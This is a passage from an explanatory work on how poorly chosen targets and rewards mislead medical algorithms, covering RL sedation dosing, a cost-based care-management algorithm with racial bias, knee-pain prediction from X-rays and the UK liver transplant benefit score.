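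Some of these programs could not have learned about death even with a survival term in the reward, because their records contained no deaths. Prasad and colleagues and Yu and colleagues excluded patients who died in care, and all 1,757 patients in the 2021 propofol study survived. A survival term would therefore have given every patient the same score. Prasad and colleagues reasoned that deaths in intensive care are largely due to factors other than how doctors wean patients off the ventilator. Yet in their introduction they link prolonged ventilation and oversedation to higher mortality.

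### Pain alone, or pain and death

In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) suspected that a program rewarded only for lowering pain might favour treatment that tends to precede death, if that treatment is also associated with lower pain scores. They tested this on 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that also supplied the discharge summaries for the sepsis work. An earlier version, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, appeared in January 2026.

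Every hour, their program recommends doses of four types of drug: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines (another group of sedatives) and dexmedetomidine, a sedative that slows breathing less than most. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, pain scores and sedation levels. The reward in each hour is

−*a* × (pain score ÷ maximum score) ÷ *T* − *b* × (1 in the last hour if the patient died, otherwise 0).

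*T* is the length of the stay in hours, and a death counts if it happened by 30 days after discharge. Over the whole stay, these rewards add up to

−(*a* × average pain + *b* × death),

where average pain runs from 0 to 1 and death is either 0 or 1. Policy A ignores death, so its *b* is zero. For policy B, *b* is ten times *a*. Training also penalized both policies for departing from the doctors' doses, much as the traffic and insulin repairs penalized departures from a trusted policy.

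Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely the doctors' doses matched each policy's recommendations in the one-fifth of stays they had kept out of training. They checked whether closer agreement went with less pain and fewer deaths, and how the recommendations changed for patients with more *comorbidities*, or other illnesses.

| | Policy A (pain only) | Policy B (pain and death) |
|---|---|---|
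| Correlation between agreement and mortality | +0.119 | −0.316 |
| Pain when agreement was higher | Lower | Lower, with a stronger correlation |
| Opioid dose relative to doctors', as comorbidity rose | Rose | Fell |
| Propofol dose relative to doctors', as comorbidity rose | Fell | Rose |

The policies were similar to the doctors' practice on average and differed from it mainly for complex patients. For one patient with many serious comorbidities, policy B tended to recommend less opioid than the doctor gave or policy A recommended. Romero-Hernández and Camara note that guidelines also favour cautious opioid dosing in fragile patients. Propofol accounted for much of the link between policy B and lower mortality.

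Neither policy received diagnoses, so both must have inferred comorbidity from the patient's measurements and earlier treatment. The researchers had trained the network that summarizes this history partly to predict death. Policy A therefore probably had information about which patients were likely to die, but its reward did not favor keeping them alive. The omission was in the objective, as with the ambulance at the invented junction.

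Xu and colleagues, who designed the medR sepsis reward, argue against rewarding survival directly. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good treatment, so a program can wrongly attribute the outcome to doses that made no difference, which they call "superstitious learning". They prefer to reward physical stabilization during the stay and to use mortality only for choosing between candidate rewards. Using mortality that way might also have revealed the problem with policy A. But policy A's reward was also an immediate signal that left out death, so their approach is safe only if the immediate signals cover what matters.

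### How much risk the reward accepts

Romero-Hernández and Camara gave death the larger weight so that one certain death would outweigh any possible pain relief. But most dosing decisions change the chance of death only slightly, and the reward then allows pain relief to offset the added risk. Suppose a higher opioid dose lowers average pain by 0.2, or two points on a 0-to-10 scale. The higher dose scores better under Policy B's reward as long as it adds less than two percentage points to the chance of death, because 10 × 0.02 is 0.2. Relieving the worst possible pain for the whole stay would offset an increase of ten percentage points in the chance of death.

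The actual rate also depends on the length of the stay, because the program discounts each hour by 1% relative to the one before. Pain counts throughout the stay, while the penalty for death comes only in the last hour, so the discount shrinks the penalty for death more. At the start of a five-day stay, lowering pain by 0.2 throughout counts as much as lowering the risk of death by 3.9 percentage points. For a two-week stay, the figure is about 17 points. For stays longer than about 15 days, relieving the worst possible pain would outweigh a certain death. The equations that define the two policies' goals leave out the discount, so the researchers may not have intended this.

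A hard constraint against any dose that raises the risk of death would forbid a lot of ordinary pain relief, because opioids carry some risk. So would a priority rule that always put survival first. Patients accept small risks for relief every day, so a weight is easier to defend here than it was for the ambulance, provided someone has chosen it for its effect on patients.

Romero-Hernández and Camara describe choosing the ten-to-one ratio, along with technical settings such as the learning rate, by how well the networks performed on validation data. Validation performance can identify a ratio that trains well, but it can't show how much risk a patient would accept for less pain. Patients who can communicate are the best judges of that. For others, doctors could rely on the patient's earlier statements and on the family, as they do for decisions about life support. A hospital would still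 need a default ratio for emergencies, and clinicians and former patients could help set it. The program could also show the doctor several doses, with the expected pain and risk for each, and leave the choice to the people involved.

The same default is unlikely to suit a patient who is near death. A man with advanced cancer might have a 95% chance of dying within the period the reward covers. A higher opioid dose would lower his average pain from 0.6 to 0.45 and raise his chance of death to 97%. Ignoring the discount, policy B's reward would rise by 0.15 for the pain relief and fall by 0.2 for the added risk of death, so it favours the lower dose. He might prefer that dose too if he hopes to see a relative who is travelling to the hospital, or he might want the relief. The reward wouldn't help much with his hope of seeing the relative either, because it treats a death tomorrow the same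 as a death three weeks from now.

If his chance of death were the same at either dose, the relative weight of pain relief and survival wouldn't matter, and the reward would be higher for the dose that left him in less pain. But the program would have to estimate correctly that the higher dose made no difference to his chance of death, and an estimate based on past records could easily be wrong.

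### Whether the doses explain the deaths

Agreement with a policy may only reflect how ill the patients were, as with the AI Clinician's sepsis advice, so the correlations don't show that policy A's doses kill patients or that policy B's doses save them. Suppose an opioid's dose has no effect on survival, and doctors give 10 mg to 100 patients with few comorbidities, of whom 10 die, and 30 mg to 100 patients with many, of whom 30 die. Patients whose doses agree with a policy of 30 mg for everyone then have 30% mortality, compared with 10% for those whose doses agree with a policy of 10 mg for everyone, so the high-dose policy looks more dangerous than the low-dose one.

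The study's results fit this pattern. Policy A reinforced the dosing typical of patients with more comorbidities, and policy B moved away from it as comorbidity increased. Romero-Hernández and Camara report rank correlations without adjusting for how ill patients were. They acknowledge *confounding by indication*, in which the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome, and call their findings preliminary associations.

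Comfort care could make the confounding worse. Doctors often increase opioids to keep a dying patient comfortable, and the patient then dies of the illness. A program penalized for deaths may learn to avoid the doses that gave such patients relief. This would be the asthma error in reverse, with a helpful treatment appearing harmful because doctors gave it to dying patients. The paper doesn't mention excluding patients on comfort care.

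Policy A's reward may still be dangerous. Opioids can depress breathing, and a reward that ignores death does not penalize a fatal dose that lowers pain scores. This weakness is clear from the reward formula alone. The records provide weaker evidence that it would cause deaths in practice.

The correlations are also modest. Squaring them shows that one ranking accounts for 1.4% of the variation in the other for policy A and 10% for policy B. Both have p-values below 0.0001, but the test set had about 9,400 stays, so even a correlation of 0.02 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the patients came from one hospital system in Boston, which may use opioids and propofol differently from hospitals elsewhere. The published comparison covers only two weights on death, zero and ten, and the researchers plan a fuller test of how the settings affect the results.

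The agreement score can be high even when the doses differ greatly. It divides each gap between the doctor's dose and the recommended dose by the largest dose on record, then averages over the four drug types. If the largest opioid dose were 200 mg an hour, a policy that tripled the doctor's dose from 10 mg to 30 mg would lose 0.1 on opioids but only 0.025 overall. It would still score 97.5% if it matched the doctor on the other three drug types.

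Estimating each policy's value directly might not have given a clearer answer. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) evaluated their program in two ways. One method, which uses a learned model to estimate future rewards, gave scores of 0.390 for the program and −0.051 for the doctors. Weighted importance sampling, the method behind medR's estimates, reversed the order on the same hospital's patients, with −0.475 for the program and 0.283 for the doctors. The second estimate for the program was extremely uncertain because the 2,531 admissions provided about as much information as 3.33 admissions in which the doctors had followed the program.

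### Scoring pain in patients who cannot speak

Patients who can communicate can rate their pain from 0 to 10. Many patients on ventilators can't, so nurses use a behavioural scale instead, such as the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). It assigns 0 to 2 points each for facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and tolerance of the ventilator. A total of 3 or more out of 8 usually suggests pain.

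Trained nurses generally give the same patient similar CPOT scores, and scores tend to rise during painful procedures, so the scale measures visible reactions fairly reliably. It is less certain how well a score reflects the intensity of pain, since people react differently and a brain injury can change how they react. A patient given a paralysing drug can't grimace or tense a muscle, however severe the pain. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues list paralysis among the situations in which pain scales fail.

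Deep sedation can lower a score for the same reason. Suppose a man on a ventilator is grimacing and straining against the machine, and the nurse scores him 6. Extra fentanyl might bring the score down to 1 by relieving his pain. Extra propofol might also bring it down to 1 by making him too drowsy to react, although propofol doesn't treat pain. A reward based on the score would be the same for both treatments. If he is fully unconscious, he may feel nothing and the low score may be right. But sedation varies from hour to hour, and as it lightens he may be able to feel pain before he can show it.

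This makes it hard to interpret the lower pain associated with policy B, which recommended more propofol as comorbidity increased. Some of the difference could come from patients who were less able to report pain or react to it.

The records also have gaps, often when a patient can't answer. Romero-Hernández and Camara carried the last measurement forward for a limited time and then estimated missing values from the other data. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues also carried scores forward. If a woman reports a pain score of 2 just before she is sedated, the data could still show a 2 while staff reposition her broken leg. The program would then learn that the drugs she received during that time had kept her comfortable.

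If a program counts pain only in hours when staff can assess it, it could avoid the penalty by sedating patients deeply before anything painful happens. A limit on sedation depth, combined with a separate target for pain, would work better. The trial protocol in *Procedural sedative effect of remimazolam in ICU patients on invasive mechanical ventilation* used this approach. Staff used an opioid to keep the CPOT pain score at 0 and a separate drug to keep patients between lightly sedated and alert. Every morning they stopped both drugs until the patient was fully conscious, to check whether the patient could breathe without the ventilator. A pause like this also gives staff a chance to ask about pain.

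A limit can't protect every patient, because some need deep sedation or paralysis. A low pain score is not a good reason to reduce these patients' opioids, and staff may need to treat a procedure as painful if it would hurt an awake patient.

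## Cost of care and X-ray grade as stand-ins for illness and pain

Nurses judge a ventilated patient's pain from behaviour because the patient can't describe it. People with arthritic knees can say how much they hurt, but their chance of surgery also depends on a radiologist's grade of the X-ray, which matches reported pain poorly. American health systems have used the cost of a patient's care to decide who is ill enough for extra help. For both X-ray grades and cost, researchers traced the harm to the measure and trained new models to predict something else. They tested the new models only on past records, but the cost-based algorithm was already affecting patients.

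### A cost forecast used to find the sickest patients

*Care-management programs* give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose which patients to enroll. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They don't name the developer, but Wyden (2024), then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

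The researchers had records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the researchers classed as White. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

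The score predicted the total cost of a patient's care in the coming year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

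The forecast could predict cost accurately but misjudge illness because Black patients received less care when they were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) emphasizes socioeconomic status and access to insurance. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap at this hospital, but the gap may be wider where many patients are uninsured.

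In an invented example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients who can easily see a doctor and $1,600 for patients who can't. The program admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. Even if the predictions are perfect, a patient with five conditions qualifies if access is easy ($10,000) but not if it is hard ($8,000).

Adding inputs wouldn't help either. The pneumonia model lacked a fact about how doctors had treated its patients, whereas this algorithm already received the patients' diagnoses but was trained to use them only to predict spending.

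### Retraining on avoidable costs and chronic illness

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. This often-quoted figure is an ideal, because the simulation used each patient's race and recorded illnesses to make the swaps, which a model that excludes race and has to forecast illness can't do.

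The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. *Avoidable costs* are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, in records the researchers had not used for training.

| Prediction target | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
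|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without adding race to the inputs or imposing a quota.

Total cost was a poor target even for a health system that runs these programs partly to save money, because it was a poor way to find the spending that a program might prevent. The programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they tend to increase spending on primary care. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as the 18.7% for those selected by the total-cost model. The model trained on avoidable costs did better than both and still selected many more Black patients than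 the total-cost model.

None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the program. Health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs benefit most, but a very ill patient who already has excellent care may gain little from another nurse. Testing that assumption requires estimating the program's effect on each kind of patient, as in the radiotherapy example.

Doctors reviewed many of the cases, so they had a chance to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. At this hospital, at least, the doctors' review did little to make up for the algorithm's wrong target.

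The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the developer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The repeated analysis is good evidence that the fault extended beyond one hospital, particularly since the developer had little to gain from confirming it. But the 84% comes from a test on records, and the paper describes only a plan to include such improvements in a future version.

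### Illness that no one diagnosed

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has recorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists substandard care and barriers to access as causes of underdiagnosis in medical data. In the hospital's records, Black patients were sicker than White patients but averaged fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 versus 4.94), so doctors had fewer routine appointments in which to notice a new illness.

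Suppose two women have diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. One sees her doctor regularly and has been diagnosed with all three. The other rarely goes, and nobody has tested her kidneys, so her record lists only two. A model trained to predict recorded conditions will predict two for patients like the second woman and rank her lower, as the cost model would.

The health target is still probably better than total cost, because one appointment can be enough to record diabetes, while a patient's costs stay low for as long as she goes without treatment. Blood tests can add information about severity, but only for patients who get tested. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the original finding still holds, because the true gap at equal scores was larger than the recorded gap of one condition.

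Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't publish the hospital's records, so they released a synthetic dataset that imitates them. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used it to look for errors that an overall average hides. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and sorted the records into *pockets*, sets of records that are similar in the features that predict illness. For each pocket they calculated

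μ = average of (predicted illness − actual illness)

and δ, which is μ for Black patients minus μ for White patients.

Suppose the model predicts four conditions for every patient in a very ill subgroup, where White patients actually average 4.5 and Black patients average 5. The errors are −0.5 and −1, so the model underestimates illness in both groups, and δ is −0.5. The larger error disadvantages Black patients, and they are disadvantaged further if they are also more likely to be in this subgroup.

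Modenesi and colleagues found both problems in the synthetic data. The score had no detectable error overall, but it underestimated illness in about a third of the records, those of the sickest patients, and overestimated it in the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Raising the scores of the sickest patients would address the underestimation but could leave the gap between Black and White patients unchanged. These results add detail to the 2019 evidence but don't independently replicate it, because the synthetic records imitate the same hospital's patients.

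### What health systems did next

Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee in his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied "remain in use today". He also told the committee that it was unclear whether the algorithm from the 2019 study was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. The written testimony doesn't name any health system that had replaced cost with a health target, so the repair may have worked on records without reaching many patients.

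Obermeyer proposed that public programs such as Medicare use their buying power to make developers state exactly what an algorithm predicts. Developers could then not sell a cost forecast as a measure of "health needs", as many still did. Evaluators would test the algorithm's accuracy on independent data, overall and for protected groups, without needing to see how it works. (Obermeyer disclosed that he co-founded a company that offers such evaluations.) The rule about naming the target is essential because the 2019 algorithm would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted cost.

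*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has evaluators check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and uses the cost study as its example. The checklist shows that researchers know about this problem, but not that hospitals check for it before buying a model.

### Pain that the X-ray grade missed

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. Radiologists usually grade its severity in the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Many people with low grades are in pain, and many with visible damage have little or none. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (2018), Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues suggested that earlier analyses may have left out the X-ray features that best distinguish painful knees.

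Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients, even when their X-ray grades are the same. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that the grade misses damage inside the knee. The right treatment depends on the cause, since surgery can remove a damaged joint but can't relieve stress at home.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a study by Pierson and colleagues as an example of machine learning designed to remedy a health disparity. Other researchers had trained neural networks to reproduce the radiologist's grade, so those networks also miss whatever the grade misses. Pierson's team instead trained a network to predict how much pain the patient reported.

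The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients to develop the network and 11,320 from another 1,295 patients to test it. Each observation paired an X-ray with the patient's pain score for one knee, on a scale where 0 is the worst and 100 means no pain. They started with a network that had already learned to recognize ordinary photographs and trained it further to minimize

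(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (radiologist's reading − predicted reading)².

The sum covers the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for, such as bony growths. Predicting these helped the network learn medically relevant patterns, and the weight λ set how much they counted. The radiologists' readings were never inputs to the network, so its pain score for a new patient depended only on the X-ray.

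To compare that score with the standard grade, the researchers fitted the equation

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity,

first with the grade as the measure of severity and then with the network's score. Here *b* is the difference in pain between two groups of patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure. If severity explained the whole difference, *b* would be zero.

| Groups compared | Difference in pain, in points | With the standard grade | With the network's score |
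|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43% (margin of error 33% to 56%). The network's score clearly accounted for more, though exactly how much more is uncertain. Radiologists' readings of MRI scans, available for 22% of the observations, did no better than the grade. They accounted for 2% of the racial difference among those observations, compared with 52% for the network's score.

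The choice of training patients also mattered. When the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data, the network trained to predict reported pain still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the X-ray grade did. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade.

### What the network may have learned

Reported pain depends on more than damage to the knee. A man who expects his knees to ache at 70 may report less pain than another man with the same damage, and poor sleep or an exhausting job may make pain worse. A critic could say that the new target replaces a medical measurement with a subjective one.

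Much of this variation should average out. Suppose two people have identical X-rays but report pain scores of 60 and 80 because one is under more stress. The network receives the same image for both, so it minimizes squared error by predicting 70 for each. Circumstances can affect the prediction only if they correlate with something visible on an X-ray, and some probably do. Heavy manual work, for example, could both damage a knee in a recognizable way and leave a person exhausted. The network would then associate the visible damage with all the extra pain, including any caused by exhaustion.

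A more serious worry is that the network learned to recognize race. If its score only recorded whether a patient was Black, the equation would attribute the entire racial difference to "severity" and *b* would fall to zero, even though the score contained no information about knees. The best evidence against this is that the network predicted pain better than the standard grade among Black patients alone and among other patients alone, where recognizing race gives no advantage. It also did better within each income and education group and at every level of body weight.

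Two other checks make it less likely that the result reflects passing moods or a quirk of one clinic's equipment. Among people who reported the same pain at the start, those with worse network scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. When the researchers trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, it still accounted for 31% of the racial difference in pain on average, compared with 7% for the grade.

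These results don't show what the network detects in the X-rays. The 19 radiological features together account for 73% of the variation in its score, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest. The score explains only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so it is a poor guide to how much a particular patient hurts. More than half of the racial difference in pain remains unexplained, and causes outside the knee could account for much of it.

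There is little independent evidence. Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, also predicted patients' pain grades from knee scans, with an AUC of 0.72. Their result supports the idea that images contain information about pain, but their scans also came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The knee-pain researchers called for tests in other populations.

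### Access to knee replacement

American guidelines for knee replacement require only some damage on the X-ray, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. In the study's data, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids compared with other patients.

The researchers simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for surgery if the patient is in severe pain and the X-ray grade is 3 or more. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely arthritic. Among Black patients' knees, the share eligible for surgery rose from 11% to 22%, and the share in severe pain but ineligible fell from 51% to 40%. For lower-income patients, eligibility rose from 10% to 13%.

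Both rules require severe pain, so the change wouldn't send people to surgery because of an X-ray alone. But the simulation doesn't show how surgeons decide, and no one in the study had an operation because of the network's score. A replacement could relieve the newly eligible patients' pain if the score reflects real damage that the grade misses. If the score instead reflects something that merely goes with pain, surgery would expose them to the risks of a major operation for little benefit. Researchers can't tell which is true from past records, because patients with low grades and high network scores have seldom had the operation. A trial could offer earlier surgery to a randomly chosen group of these patients and compare their pain a year later with that of the patients who waited.

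## Liver transplants: urgency, benefit and quality of life

There aren't enough livers for transplant, and most come from people who have died. At the end of March 2025, 781 people were on the UK waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs. It ranks most adults on the list with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer a liver would help them live but doesn't account for how they feel while they wait. Unlike the sepsis and sedation programs, this formula is in use. It has been used since 2018 to help decide who gets a liver, so there is evidence about what happened to real patients.

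### How the score works

Before 2018, each transplant centre received livers from its own geographic zone and chose recipients by estimated need. In 2013, the service asked a working group to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined the list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe the modelling in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated who would have received previously donated livers under different rules.

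Ranking by urgency alone can give a liver to someone who is likely to die even with it, while ranking by survival after transplant alone favours people who could manage without one. Ranking by the difference between the two predictions did best, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began using it on 20 March 2018. The score is

expected years alive in the next five with this liver − expected years alive in the next five without a transplant.

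Each term here is the patient's expected time alive during the five years, calculated as the area under a curve of their chance of being alive at each moment. The survival functions for ambulance dispatch instead give a single chance of survival. Someone who is equally likely to die tomorrow or to live past the fifth year has an expectation of about 2.5 years.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 and seven. In the NHS list, the facts used for every patient include age, type of disease, year of joining the list and five blood measurements. They also include whether the patient is in hospital, needs kidney support, has had abdominal surgery or has fluid in the abdomen. The other four apply only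 to patients with liver cancer: hepatitis C, the number and size of the tumours, and the level of a protein that some tumours release. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death. None of the inputs records pain, itching, sleep or the ability to work.

The score doesn't apply to super-urgent patients, who come first under a priority rule. It also applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. If a donor died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the local transplant centre, which chooses the patient. These livers carry about twice the risk of transplant failure.

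### What the five-year limit does

In an invented example, a 25-year-old can expect to live 2.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one. A 60-year-old can expect 1.0 and 4.2. Their scores, the years gained, are 2.8 and 3.2, so the 60-year-old gets the liver. But the 25-year-old might live another 40 years with it and the 60-year-old another 12, and years after the fifth don't count toward the score. With a ten-year limit, the expected years might be 2.3 and 9.2 for the younger patient and 1.1 and 7.4 for the older one. The scores would be 6.9 and 6.3, and the younger patient would get the liver.

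The five-year limit gives every later year a weight of zero, which Pan and colleagues would call a wrong scope. Most recipients live for most of the five years, so the forecast with a transplant is near its maximum for nearly everyone, and the ranking depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a liver. The 25-year-old would overtake the 60-year-old only by becoming ill enough for the forecast without a transplant to fall below 1.6 years.

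PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The organisations want the service to consider giving more weight to later years now that more data exist.

A short window is still defensible, because long forecasts are less reliable. The younger patient can also wait for another liver. If one arrives in six months, treating the 60-year-old first may save both patients. But this argument fails if newly listed older patients keep going ahead of the younger one, who then becomes too ill for a transplant.

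### Younger patients

The joint statement quotes a modelling study of 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. The researchers combined the patients' ages and blood results with synthetic data to calculate their scores. These are the medians, in days, out of a possible 1,826:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
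| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Younger and older patients were equally ill according to UKELD, the British measure of liver disease severity, with a median of 56 in each group. Their predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same, so almost the whole gap comes from the forecast that younger patients would live longer without one. Some older patients scored high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

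Age can be a legitimate predictor of death, and older patients may well be in more danger than younger ones with the same UKELD. But the forecast without a transplant is hard to check. Once patients receive a liver, nobody can observe how long they would have survived without it, and if the sickest patients receive one soonest, the records can make waiting look safer than it is. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) shows that only 5% to 6% of the adults who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2016 were still on it two years later, so forecasts for the third, fourth and fifth years without a transplant probably depend on very few patients. The Edinburgh researchers also warn that limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate.

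The official review also gives outcomes by age for patients who joined the list in each quarter. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest quarterly share of patients who had a transplant within a year.

| Age | Joined March 2016 to March 2017 | Joined March 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–39 | 64–76% | 40–56% |
| 40–49 | 65–71% | 38–66% |
| 50–59 | 66–74% | 55–69% |
| 60 or over | 68–79% | 64–78% |

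Before the scheme, age made little difference to a patient's chance of receiving a transplant within a year. Since then, that chance has fallen sharply for patients under 40 and only slightly for those over 60. Most of the younger patients who did not receive a transplant within a year were still waiting for one. Among those aged 25 to 39, the share still on the list after a year rose from 15–21% to 33–50%.

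Each quarterly figure for that age group covers only 20 to 40 people, so some of the variation is due to chance. The figures also include livers that centres allocated without the score. But a general shortage of livers would not by itself explain why the fall was so much larger for younger patients.

AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that nobody under 45 can score high enough for priority, however ill they are. His claim is stronger than the Edinburgh finding that many younger patients would have to be extremely ill to get priority. But both the modelling and the official outcomes support the view that the scheme has put younger patients at a disadvantage.

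### Liver cancer and changes to the score

The scheme also seems to have worked badly at first for people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. Before it began, these patients did better on the list than those with chronic liver disease. Of the cancer patients who joined between March 2016 and March 2017, 4% to 7% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, depending on the quarter in which they joined. For those who joined between March 2020 and March 2021, the range was 12% to 27%. Between the same two periods, the range for patients with chronic liver disease fell from 8–18% to 7–12%.

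The pandemic affected both groups but may have harmed cancer patients more, because a tumour can grow too large for a transplant during a delay. The score is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Each quarter also included only a few dozen cancer patients. In a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued for more transparency. The patient organisations cite it when describing an "unintended consequence" for patients with liver cancer.

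NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score's survival forecasts on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, it set the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although this factor had been statistically significant. Two such patients with the same results now get the same score even if only one is in hospital. If being in hospital had previously raised scores, the change would also have moved cancer patients up the ranking relative to inpatients without cancer.

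The patient organisations say the service adjusted the algorithm to help cancer patients, but they don't specify the change, and they asked whether it had worked. Among patients who joined the waiting list between March 2023 and March 2024, 3% to 13% of those with cancer died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 6% to 11% of those with chronic liver disease. So the gap had mostly closed, though the end of the pandemic may have helped.

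The scheme has also been interrupted twice without a change to the formula. An untested change in September 2019 affected which patients appeared in the rankings until the service removed it eight days later. From March to July 2020, centres could give a liver to any clinically urgent patient instead of the named one.

A wider review began in 2024. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) invited patients to comment on draft recommendations that September. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* later announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, would lead its implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the difference between predicted survival with and without a transplant.

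### Deaths on the waiting list

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes a scheme that aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Allen and colleagues report that it met its objectives in the first two years. Deaths on the list fell significantly, patients survived longer from the day they joined, and survival after transplant did not get worse. The official review covers a longer period, and its figures for people who "died or became too ill" include patients whom doctors moved to the super-urgent list.

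| Joined the list (years from March) | Transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | Not given |
| 2018/19 (scheme begins) | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
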